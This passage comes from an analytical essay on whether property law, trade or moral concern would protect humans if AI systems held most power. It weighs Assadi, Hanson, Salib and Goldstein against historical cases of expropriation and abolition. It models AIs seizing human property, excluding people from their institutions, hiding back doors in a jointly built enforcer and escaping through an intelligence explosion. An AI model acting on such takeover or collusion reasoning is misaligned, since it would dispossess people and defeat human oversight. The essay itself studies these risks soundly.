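In each of these countries, the stronger party's own institutions decided whether the weaker party had a right, what it was worth and how long it would last. American federal judges interpreted the treaties, and Congress could still override the treaties. New Zealand's Parliament created the Tribunal and could abolish it with an ordinary vote. Canada has gone furthest in limiting its own power, because its constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, but the Crown still decided how much to pay for its own breach.

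The claimants could also vote, train as lawyers, stand for Parliament and marry into the majority, and some became judges. If AI systems one day held most of the power and had broken a promise to people, a legal claim could recover what people had lost only if the AIs had something like courts, let people use them and obeyed the rulings. People would also have to survive as communities long enough to bring the case.

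Even sympathetic judges refused to decide some questions. In *Mabo*, the High Court rejected the old idea that Australia had belonged to nobody, but held that no Australian court could question whether Britain had rightly acquired sovereignty over the country, because the court's own authority came from that acquisition.

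## Whether a shared property system protects people who are no longer useful

The tribes of Washington State won their half of the salmon in federal courts that other Americans also relied on, and most of those Americans wanted the courts obeyed. Robin Hanson and Guive Assadi think this kind of reliance could protect people from AI, even after nobody needs human work. If AIs settled their own disputes under the same property law that protected people, robbing people would weaken a law the AIs needed.

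### Retiring among robots

Hanson made his case in a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, after asking his students what sort of robots they would want. Most wanted weak, short-lived robots of low status. Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. A worker would look for a place that valued her skills, while a pensioner would care more about friends, low prices and safety from thieves. Neither would choose a country because its people were sickly or gave the right answers in surveys about values. Hanson thinks people living among far more capable robots would be like the pensioner. They would have little to sell, but their savings could support them comfortably if the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves.

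That explains why people should want law-abiding robots, but not why the robots would keep obeying the law. Guive Assadi suggests that they would be afraid not to. His example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion even without federal land. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they leave Alaska alone is that property owners elsewhere would wonder whether they were next. People would then work and invest less, and there would be less to buy with the stolen money.

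Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many AIs work, trade and save, so each needs the others to respect what it owns.
2. They begin to do so while people still run the economy, and therefore under human property law.
3. If they later took everything from people, every owner would see that the weak and useless can lose everything.
4. Most AIs expect newer models to make them useless in turn.
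5. Each AI therefore stands to lose more from the precedent than it would gain from its share of human property.

In this scenario, people own land and shares but not the AIs, which earn and keep their own wages. Assadi does not measure the gain and loss he compares in the last step. The gain would be largest early on, when people still owned nearly everything, but that is also when AIs would most need people's cooperation.

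### When Assadi expects it to work

Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs of differing ability, because a single AI that could do everything for itself would have no trading partners to frighten. It also depends on progress being gradual enough for the AIs to build up savings under human law. He expects this because AI skills are uneven. At the end of 2025, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. AI agents now shop online, so that example is already dated, but the unevenness could persist in other kinds of work.

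The main threat to gradual progress is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. Progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time total research effort doubles, and fades if it doubles less than once. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that recent AI software has been doubling more than once. But recent research also had growing supplies of chips and data, and an explosion would have to happen without that growth, so he puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

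He told Filan that this scenario accounts for much of the risk humanity would still face if AIs had property rights. Property law would do little against an AI that suddenly outgrew the whole economy. He thinks the risk would be higher without such rights, partly because of the history of slave revolts, since an AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose by rebelling. He also assumes that AIs will not hate people.

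### Salib and Goldstein's case from trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue, but they expect peace to come from trade. In their model, people and AIs get 3,000 each if they leave each other alone. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off at peace.

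A contract not to attack would not help, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI invents a vaccine in return for computing time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side would have gained 5,001, slightly more than it could gain from a successful attack.

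This calculation treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that impatience would generally just mean more deals were needed, but if the parties are too impatient, no number of deals is enough. If each side values the next deal at d times the current one, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that means valuing next year at least 80 percent as much as this year, which a patient AI might well do. With one deal a year, almost nobody would be patient enough. Attacking also remains the best response to an attack, since it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace worthwhile only if each side trusts the other to keep it.

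Salib and Goldstein accept that the plan fails if people have nothing left to sell. An AI might buy land or metal from them for a while, but once it had what it wanted, their safety would depend on the value of their labour. In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib explains how that labour could stay valuable, using the example of an AI that wants above all to discover prime numbers. Even if it sweeps floors better than any person, it may hire people to sweep around its computers so that it can use all its own capacity on primes. Filan repeats Barnett's warning that the wage might be too low to live on, and adds that explaining the job might take more work than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen. He thinks the plan can work only if it isn't obvious that trade will end, and he hopes to use the years while trade lasts to bring AIs under further laws, perhaps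 including some that slow AI progress.

Assadi's argument is meant to cover the period after that trade has ended. This makes it more useful to people if it is right, but Assadi also has to explain why AIs would keep protecting owners who contribute nothing.

Both proposals raise the question of why a company would build an AI that could keep its wages. Assadi answers that companies would build only AIs that wanted to repay them, and so would have a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. Filan suspects that this amounts to a proposal to pause AI development. Assadi replies that it would cause a pause only if alignment turned out to be hard.

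### Drawing the line at AIs

In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could keep strict property rules among themselves and leave people out, as their example of the hen's eggs is meant to show. They also doubt that AIs would have to judge one another by past conduct. One AI might inspect another's mind to check that it was honest, or redesign itself so that others could verify its honesty. Two AIs could also supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. People could not join such an arrangement, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

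Assadi thinks this exaggerates how well AIs will understand each other. Neural networks are hard to interpret even for the AIs that run on them, and an AI could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. If AIs still have to predict each other's behaviour from the past, a record of theft remains a reason to distrust an AI. He adds that large differences in sophistication are normal among property owners today. For example, Amazon does not seize a beach ice cream seller's cart, even though he could not follow its corporate structure.

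The ice cream seller is also a citizen, and police and courts run by other people would protect him from Amazon. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to lack that protection, so they compare us with the mice that own a city on paper. But mice have never held property under a law that humans also used. The comparison works only if AIs would find human ownership as absurd as people would find ownership by mice, and Assadi disputes that they would.

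He recognises that property rules could survive but exclude people, for example if AIs protected only owners with superhuman skill at coordinating, or only AIs. He thinks alliances are more likely to mix people and AIs than to separate them, especially if AIs are not enslaved. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly recommends that people and robots live intermingled and keep peace with each other through the same institutions each group uses internally, with as few formal differences as possible.

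### Dropping the useless

Filan raises a different problem. Property rights encourage people to work and invest, but owners who produce nothing have no work to withhold if their property is taken. AIs could therefore take it and assure everyone who was still useful that their own property was safe.

Assadi answers with three kinds of AI, called A, B and C from weakest to strongest. An A model may be useful today, but it expects to live on its savings once B and C models do everything more cheaply. A rule that allowed property to be taken from those who are no longer useful would eventually apply to it too. If the C models robbed people anyway, the A models might refuse to work for the same wages, or destroy the computers they ran on so that there was nothing to steal.

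Filan points out that C models could respond by taking over those computers and running copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs, in which case robbing the current ones would achieve little. Neither settles how easily a weak AI could damage its own hardware.

The fear of obsolescence also protects people only if no generation of AI is known to be the last. If the C models know that nothing better will ever replace them, they can take the savings of retired A and B models without fearing the same treatment. The B models can foresee this, so they gain nothing by sparing people, and the A models can reason in the same way. Protection can last if nobody knows when progress will stop. The peace that Salib and Goldstein describe likewise requires a game with no fixed end. But even an AI that fears obsolescence could choose a rule that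 lets every AI, working or retired, keep its property but does not protect people's property.

### War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is Russia after the revolution. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, banned most private trade, took steps toward abolishing money and sent armed detachments to take peasants' grain. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. The First World War, the civil war and a foreign blockade caused some of this. But peasants did sow less when they expected to lose their surplus, and in 1921 Lenin replaced the seizures with a tax and let them sell the rest.

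In Russia, the seizure of property spread to people who had first gained from it. In 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership, and peasants divided the estates among themselves. Within two years the government was taking those peasants' grain. From 1929 Stalin forced them into collective farms and took their land as well. In hindsight, a peasant who took a landlord's field in 1917 had good reason to wish he had respected the landlord's title.

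It is less clear that one seizure caused the next. The Bolsheviks had opposed private ownership of land from the start, so the peasants lost theirs mainly because of the party's programme. The economic damage also came mostly from robbing people who were still producing. By about 1926, trade was partly legal again and the harvest was back near its pre-war level, though the landlords still had not got their land back. Russia could recover without repaying them because growing the grain had never depended on them.

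### Landlords

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a comparison between people who would live on rents from an AI economy and the small landowning class that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. That class also lived mainly on rents, so these people would resemble the landlords more than the peasants.

Japan dispossessed many of its landlords without frightening investors for long. In 1946, under American occupation, its parliament passed a law that made absentee landlords sell all the land they rented out and let resident landlords keep only a small plot of rented land. The government set the price, and inflation made the payment nearly worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth by 1950. Landlords sued, and in 1953 the supreme court ruled that their compensation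 had been just. Japan then had two decades of very fast growth. Investors could see which property the law covered, and the former tenants had more reason to improve fields they now owned.

The landlords kept their homes, their votes and their place in Japanese society, so this was far from total expropriation. It is still a problem for Assadi's argument, because a government took the main asset of a class that contributed little, and the rest of the property system survived. British landowners, who had votes and relatives in government throughout, fared better. They lost control of Parliament in stages between 1832 and 1911, and heavy death duties later broke up many estates, but some families are still among the country's richest.

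If AIs controlled the government, they could force most people to sell their homes without confiscating any, by taxing land at the rate a data centre's owner could afford. Such a tax would worry other AIs much less than confiscation would, because AIs that used their land productively could pay it.

### Insiders who stayed secure

American slavery is a severe test of the idea that robbing one group makes every other owner feel unsafe. By 1860 the United States held about 4 million people in slavery. They could not legally own property, and slaveholders took most of what they produced. White Americans still bought land, lent money and built railways with confidence. The law even treated slaveholding as a property right. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories, partly because a ban would deprive slaveholders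 of property without due process.

Free Black Americans had the most reason to fear being next. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a person accused of having escaped could not testify, and the federal commissioner who heard the case earned $10 for sending the accused into slavery but $5 for letting them go. In 1859 Arkansas ordered free Black people to leave the state or face enslavement. The danger spread to those whom the law could most easily mistake for slaves or treat like them, but not to white owners, who knew the law would not treat them as slaves. An AI that other AIs might confuse with a human asset would have the same reason to worry, but the rest might not.

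Abolition in 1865 cost slaveholders about $3 billion in people they had claimed to own, almost all of it without compensation. Other property owners stayed calm, and Northern investors kept financing railways and factories. They understood the reason for this taking and knew that it did not apply to them.

The removals of the 1830s showed that settlers on Indigenous land were just as sure of their own titles. Assadi might answer that slaves and Native nations never fully belonged to the white property system, whereas humans will have been in the AIs' system from the beginning. German Jews are a better match for that condition. In 1933 they numbered about 500,000, less than 1 percent of the population, and they owned shops, houses, factories and bank accounts under the same civil law as everyone else.

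The Nazi government pressed Jews to sell their businesses cheaply, and in April 1938 it ordered them to register all but modest assets. That November, after organised mobs had wrecked thousands of Jewish shops, it fined the Jewish community a billion marks. From 1941 it confiscated whatever deported Jews left behind, and officials auctioned their furniture to neighbours. The economic historians Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner have shown that most other industrial firms remained privately owned and kept considerable freedom to negotiate contracts with the state. In the mid-1930s the government also sold its shares in several large banks back to private investors.

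Assadi draws on this period for his best-known illustration, the lines that begin "first they came for". Martin Niemöller, who wrote them, was a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation, and it later imprisoned him. The regime also took property from some other Germans, including trade unions and a few industrialists who resisted it, such as Hugo Junkers and Fritz Thyssen. But a businessman who wasn't Jewish and stayed out of politics could reasonably expect to keep his factory, and many such businessmen gained factories. Niemöller wrote the lines as a warning because so many people like him had felt safe.

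The United States has also come closer to a seizure like the one in Assadi's Alaska example than the example suggests. In 1942 the government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast. They had to sell or abandon farms, shops and homes within weeks. A federal commission later estimated their lost income and property at between $149 million and $370 million in 1945 dollars, and the government paid out about $37 million under a 1948 claims law. This happened in wartime, and many families kept some of their property, but the losses did not stop their white neighbours from investing in California.

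Robbing outsiders has sometimes hurt insiders too. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which arrested merchants of Jewish descent and seized their assets. A merchant in prison could not repay his debts, so his creditors also lost money. Foreigners could not easily tell which merchant the Inquisition would arrest next, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The German government, by contrast, had made lists and could reassure everyone not on them. This suggests that people would be safer if they owed AIs money and owned firms jointly with them, so that no AI could rob people without robbing other AIs. Hanson's advice to mix people and AIs would help for the same reason.

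### Pensioners

Hanson returned to the subject of retirement in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy run by ems, software copies of human brains. Hanson argues, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib (2016), that the young do not kill pensioners and take their savings partly because this would threaten the legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have close ties to old people. He admits that the young expect to become old while ems would not expect to become human, but he thinks ems would also grow obsolete and retire.

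Caplan replies that ems would think so fast that many of their generations would pass in each human year. Small risks would add up as they do in Filan's example of 100 AI systems, so a half-percent chance per generation that ems would seize human wealth becomes about 40 percent a year. In another Econlib post (2016), he adds that the risk would probably rise as ems formed a separate identity and social network. But he expects people to copy minds so docile that ems would be no threat, so he thinks the ems' character would protect people, rather than property law.

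Pensioners have several protections that people might lack among AIs. They vote, and about three-quarters of American citizens over 65 did so in 2024, compared with less than half of those under 25. Many also have children who would otherwise have to support them. Property law probably isn't what protects American state pensions, because they don't count as ordinary property. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes for 19 years and then drew $55.60 a month. In 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and stopped his pension. The Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four in 1960, ruling that workers have no accrued property right to their benefits. Congress has been far more careful with the pensions of citizens than with that of Nestor, who could not vote and whom few voters wanted to defend.

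Private savings are a better comparison, since people would mostly hold savings in an AI economy. They are usually safe even for pensioners with no children, which supports Hanson's view. But old people who cannot defend their own interests may need someone else to notice when the law fails. April Parks, a private guardian in Las Vegas, persuaded courts to put her in charge of older people who supposedly could not look after themselves. Some learned of the hearing only afterwards. She moved them out of their homes and sold their belongings. They had owned their property under the same law as everyone else, but the courts helped her take it for years. Prosecutors charged her in 2017, after years of complaints from relatives and reporters, and she went to prison two years later.

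People living under AI courts might have the same difficulty. They could have valid title to a house and still depend on an AI to understand, bring and decide a case about it.

### Small states

Small states are in some ways closer to people among AIs, because their citizens cannot vote in the countries that could conquer them. Liechtenstein is rich, has about 40,000 people and has had no army since 1868. In 2007 a company of Swiss soldiers got lost on a night exercise and marched more than a mile into the country without anyone there noticing. Switzerland could conquer Liechtenstein quickly, and no treaty obliges another country to fight for it.

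Countries like this used to be in much more danger. In her book *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000. Of these, 66 ceased to exist, 50 of them through violence. Before 1945 a state disappeared about once every three years, and since then conquest has almost never eliminated one. Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons, growing trade and the falling value of farmland may have helped too.

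The norm protects a state's existence better than its self-rule. Fazal notes that strong states have often replaced foreign governments instead of annexing territory. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York for trial, but the United States did not annex the country. An AI that followed a similar norm might leave a country's borders intact and still decide who governed its people.

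Kuwait is the clearest case of countries defending another because they might be attacked next. Iraq, which was far stronger, occupied Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it a province. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months. Saudi Arabia feared that it would be Iraq's next target and let the coalition use its territory. The coalition's members also wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from controlling the region's oil, so they had both principled and self-interested reasons to intervene.

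East Timor declared independence from Portugal in November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. The United States and Australia valued Indonesia as an anti-communist partner and did not try to stop it, and Australia later recognised the annexation. At least 100,000 Timorese died because of the conflict before the country regained its independence in 2002. Counts like Fazal's leave out East Timor for 1975 because too few governments had recognised it as a state. The figures on conquest therefore show only what happens to states that enough other governments have recognised.

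More recent events have tested the norm. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, tried to capture its capital and declared four of its regions annexed. Many governments sent Ukraine weapons and money, partly because they feared what Russia would do next, but none of them sent an army to fight. In September 2023 Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that had governed itself for three decades without recognition from any UN member. Russian peacekeepers stationed there did not defend it, and more than 100,000 people, nearly the whole population, fled within days.

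Allies rescued Kuwait, but Liechtenstein has long been safe for other reasons. Its neighbours would gain little by conquering it, because much of its wealth is in banking and would leave as soon as troops arrived. They are also democracies whose voters would be appalled by an invasion. Humans living among AIs could not count on either protection if they owned land, which cannot be moved, and the AIs' electorate did not object to an attack. Their position would then be closer to Kuwait's, and they would need at least one powerful AI that saw an attack on them as a danger to itself.

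## Rights upheld out of moral concern

Most of the protections described so far, such as roomier pig pens, wives' property rights and revived treaties, also served the stronger party's interests or required little sacrifice from it. A case where the stronger party made a serious sacrifice to honour a right is a better test of whether it will respect rights when it doesn't need to. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best-known candidate.

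### How the campaign won

*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The campaign began when the trade was close to its peak. British ships carried 52 percent of the people taken across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar.

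By the mid-eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone acted on that belief until the 1780s. Those who then did were mainly Quakers, Methodists, Baptists and other Protestants outside the Church of England. In 1787 campaigners founded a national committee in London. Two years later Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his enslavement. In 1791 and 1792 the campaign sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equal to almost a fifth of the country's adult men. Some petitioners expected to lose money. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers, whose trade sold goods to Africa, told Parliament that they wanted the slave trade abolished anyway.

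The House of Commons voted to abolish the slave trade in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved the measure. The French Revolution then made reform look dangerous, and further bills failed. By 1806 that fear had eased and a more sympathetic government was in office. Conservatives also found abolition easier to accept than wider voting rights, because most of its effects would be overseas. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

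The campaigners had expected slavery itself to fade once planters could buy no more captives. It did not, and in 1823 they began a second campaign to free everyone enslaved in the colonies. An electoral reform in 1832 raised Dissenters' share of voters to about 21 percent. The next year nearly 1.5 million people signed petitions against slavery, about twice as many as could vote, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act.

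Other countries kept buying slaves, so Britain also tried to stop their ships. At their height, the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet, according to a study by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). Over the campaign, the navy captured some 1,600 ships carrying about 150,000 people. The trade still continued at about 525,000 people per decade until 1850, because slavers could switch to the flag of a country that did not allow British searches. That year British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban. Cuba, the last large buyer, banned imports in 1867.

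### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.78 percent of national income a year for 60 years. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of their national income in development aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

| Source of loss | Percent of national income per year |
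|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slave trade, including goods sold to slavers | 0.55 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost sugar shipping | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The rows add up to 1.95, but the published total is right if it leaves out exports to West Africa, perhaps because they overlap with the goods sold to slavers.

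The historian Alan Lester objects to presenting the whole sum as the cost of the navy's patrols. Only the first row is spending on suppressing the slave trade, and it is a small fraction of the total. Most of the rest is money Britons would have made if they had kept trading slaves and using slave labour.

Lester is right about the patrols, but the forgone earnings are still relevant to AI. An AI that left people their land would not have to pay them anything, but it would give up whatever it could have done with the land. Nobody can observe forgone earnings, and Kaufmann and Pape's figure is probably too high if merchants found other profitable uses for their ships and money.

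### Whether Britain really gained

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that abolition suited British business. Brandon (2017), in *From Williams's Thesis to Williams Thesis*, finds a strong and a weak version of this argument in the book. In the strong version, the sugar colonies were in decline and slavery had become incompatible with industrial capitalism. In the weak version, economic change only made it possible for a moral campaign to succeed. In his earlier doctoral thesis, Williams was closer to the weak version and gave the campaigners' ideals more credit.

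The strong version of Williams's argument has not held up well. In *Econocide* (1977), Drescher argued that British slavery was at the height of its potential when Parliament banned the trade, and that public pressure forced the country to act against its economic interests. Later figures support him, since sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter in the 35 years after the ban, while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books accepts that Drescher undercut a vital part of Williams's case, but suggests that later work by the historian David Eltis could be read as restating some of Williams's central points.

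The sugar duties give the weak version some support, because the same public that had signed petitions in enormous numbers would not pay more for sugar indefinitely. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra because high duties kept out cheaper foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Voters brought up the cost of living, free traders joined them, and in 1846 Parliament voted to remove the difference between the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba then rose sharply.

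Kaufmann and Pape argue that the abolitionist campaigners cared less about Africans' equal worth than about saving England from corruption and God's anger. James Stephen, a leading abolitionist, wrote in 1807 that the country should look to Africa and the West Indies for the source of God's wrath. Someone who opposes slavery because he fears divine punishment is responding to a stronger party with leverage over him, even if that party exists only in his beliefs. Many campaigners surely felt both pity and fear, and we cannot determine from the petitions how much each contributed.

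Politicians also had electoral reasons, because after 1832 the two main parties were often so evenly matched that Dissenters could decide who governed. Gwee and Tan nevertheless find that ideology best explains how members of Parliament voted on whether to keep the patrols. Enslaved people had some leverage too. A large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 showed that slavery would be expensive to maintain, and Thomas Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, warned of civil war in the colonies.

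Even so, self-interest does not seem enough to explain why Britain gave up so much for so long. The case shows that a minority with strong moral concern can commit a whole country to its cause if others need its support. If AIs came to hold power, people might benefit in the same way from a minority of AIs that cared about them, provided the other AIs needed that minority for something.

### Paying the owners

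The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 set aside £20 million in compensation, about 40 percent of what the government spent that year, according to Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* (2020). All of it went to slave owners. The more than 800,000 people (Anson and Bennett, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, 2022) the act emancipated received nothing. The act describes the owners as "the Persons hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves" (Irish Statute Book, *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*).

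Everyone over the age of six also had to keep working without pay as an "apprentice". The owners still felt badly treated. Papers in The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* include a complaint in which the writer asks whether it was just "that the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer". Apprenticeship ended in 1838 after another round of petitions, in which petitioners argued that the country had paid for the freedom of people who were still not free.

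Most abolitionists had opposed compensation because they did not think anyone could rightfully own a person. But Parliament was full of property owners who feared the precedent of taking property without payment. This is some evidence for Assadi's claim that owners protect one another's property. It also shows that such protection does little for people whom the law counts as property, since enslaved people received no compensation for their unpaid labor.

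Many of the people the navy rescued at sea also remained unfree. Lester writes that British officials forced at least 8,000 of them into the army and navy and bound many others to unpaid work for up to 14 years. They later shipped about 15,000 from Sierra Leone to the West Indies, where planters were short of workers after emancipation. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, adds that those handed over to the authorities in Cuba and Brazil lived little better than slaves. Britain spent money and lives to rescue these people but largely ignored what they wanted, which for many was to go home.

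### Peoples left alone

Governments have let some isolated peoples run their own lives while offering them very little help. North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands, covers about 60 square kilometres and has perhaps 50 to 200 inhabitants. They hunt and fish with bows and spears and usually drive visitors away.

Outsiders did not always respect this. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off two adults and four children. The adults soon fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with presents. Indian officials and anthropologists began leaving coconuts on the beach in 1967, and in 1991 some islanders took them from the visitors' hands. The government ended these trips a few years later. Contact with the British had already helped to kill most of the neighbouring Great Andamanese, largely through disease.

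India now bans anyone from landing on North Sentinel Island and patrols the surrounding sea. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American who had come to convert them to Christianity. India could easily have sent soldiers to arrest the killers, but it prosecuted none of them and left Chau's body on the island. In March 2025 police did arrest another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, who had landed for a few minutes and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke.

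Brazil adopted a similar policy in 1987. Until then, government agents had sought out isolated groups and won them over with tools and other gifts, often to clear the way for roads and ranches. Many groups lost half their members or more to disease within a few years. Sydney Possuelo and other agents who had led such missions persuaded Funai, the government's Indigenous affairs agency, to stop. Funai now tries to keep outsiders off isolated groups' land and makes contact only in an emergency or when a group seeks it. It has recorded more than 100 reports of isolated groups and confirmed fewer than 30.

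The policy has sometimes been weak because the government had little will to enforce it. In 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro's government put a former missionary in charge of Funai's work with isolated peoples, although a court later suspended his appointment. Bruno Pereira, who had held the same post until 2019, was helping Indigenous patrols guard the Javari Valley when illegal fishermen murdered him and the journalist Dom Phillips in June 2022. Two months later, Funai agents found the body of a man who had lived alone in the forest of Rondônia for about 26 years. Ranchers and land-grabbers had probably killed the rest of his people. Funai never learned his name, but it had kept several thousand hectares of forest closed for him alone.

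In 2025 the campaign group Survival International counted at least 196 isolated groups in ten countries, most of them in Brazil. It warned that half could disappear within a decade unless governments did more to keep out loggers, miners and other intruders.

Isolated peoples have almost no leverage. They pay no taxes, cast no votes and could not stop an army. Protecting them is therefore good evidence of moral concern, although governments also gain some international credit for it. It is much weaker evidence that this concern can last when protecting them means giving up a lot. Nobody has found anything valuable on North Sentinel. But in 2022 India approved a huge port, airport and new town on Great Nicobar, an island farther south near one of the world's busiest shipping routes. The island is home to the Shompen, a people of a few hundred, most of whom avoid outsiders. The government says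 it will protect them, but many anthropologists fear the project will destroy them.

### Infants and severely disabled people

A newborn baby cannot fight, work, trade or keep a promise, yet killing one is a crime everywhere. Modern law lets a baby own property and provides an adult to defend that right in court. It usually gives the same rights to people whose disabilities are so severe that they will never support themselves. Rich countries also spend large sums on their care. Such protection costs more than leaving an island's people alone, and it also covers people who have no family.

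These protections have not always existed, and they can fail. A Roman father could legally abandon an unwanted baby to die, and the empire made infanticide a capital crime only in 374. Killing a child had long been illegal in twentieth-century Ireland, but an official inquiry found that about 9,000 children had died in 18 homes for unmarried mothers and their babies, roughly 15 percent of the children who had lived there. Many died of infections in crowded, underfunded buildings. The authorities knew about the death rates at the time, but few influential people cared much about these children.

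Disabled people have suffered from deliberate policy as well as neglect. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise a young woman it had labelled feeble-minded. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. In Germany, the Nazi government began killing disabled patients in 1939, after years of propaganda about how much they cost. It gassed about 70,000 people before a bishop, Clemens von Galen, and others protested publicly. Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. About 250,000 people died in all. The protests came from relatives, clergy and neighbours, because the patients had no means of resisting.

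In 1982 a boy with Down syndrome was born in Bloomington, Indiana, with a blocked gullet that surgeons could probably have repaired. His parents refused the operation, the state's courts let them, and he died after six days, although other couples had offered to adopt him. Two years later Congress required states that wanted federal child-protection money to treat most such refusals as medical neglect. The boy's death helped other babies only because it upset people who had never met him.

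An AI could not share all the reasons that people have for these laws. Every voter was once a baby, and most babies have relatives who love them. Anyone could become severely disabled after an accident, so people who support care for disabled people are partly insuring themselves. Some people seem to care about strangers' children without any such reason, but we cannot tell from the law how strong that concern would be by itself.

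### Giving and taking in the laboratory

Economists have tried to isolate concern for others with an experiment called the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player a sum such as $10, and that player decides how much to give to a stranger. The stranger has no say and usually never learns who the giver was. A player who cares only about money would keep all of it.

Christoph Engel combined the results of more than 100 papers in *Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (2011). In these games, one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another, who has no say. Players gave away about 28 percent on average. About 36 percent of them gave nothing, 17 percent split the money equally and 5 percent gave it all away. Historically, people have often treated those under their power much worse.

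John List showed in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) that the result depends heavily on what dictators are allowed to do. In his basic version, both players received $5 and the dictator got another $5 to divide. About 71 percent of dictators gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. When List changed one rule, letting dictators also take up to $5 from the other player, only about 10 percent gave anything. The average dictator took roughly $2.50, and more than 40 percent took the full $5.

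Giving nothing is the meanest choice in the basic game, so people may give a dollar or two to avoid feeling mean. In List's version they can also take money, so not taking the other player's $5 already seems decent. This version is closer to a conqueror's situation, because a conqueror can nearly always take.

List also tried a version in which both players had worked for their money. The dictators had the same power to take, but about two-thirds neither gave nor took anything. Their respect for what the other player had earned is encouraging for the idea of a shared property system, although the players were also fellow humans who had just done the same work.

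Even the basic result may depend on people knowing they are being studied. Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer tested this at bus stops in Las Vegas in 2013. A man who said he was in a hurry gave people casino chips and, in one version, suggested that they could share them with a stranger nearby. Nobody who was unaware of the experiment shared any chips, while people the researchers had told about it gave about as much as players usually do in a laboratory.

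### How little concern might be enough

In a 2023 public exchange with Soares, Christiano defended his view that even very slight concern could save humanity. He argued that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for humans. He estimated that people would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on satisfying those wants.

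That estimate seems reasonable. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is somewhat over $100 million. The ASPCA, an American animal charity, raises more than that by itself. Christiano's critics could answer, as one commenter on the exchange did, that people spend vastly more on eating animals than on helping them. A small wish to help animals does them little good if people have a much stronger wish for their meat and eggs.

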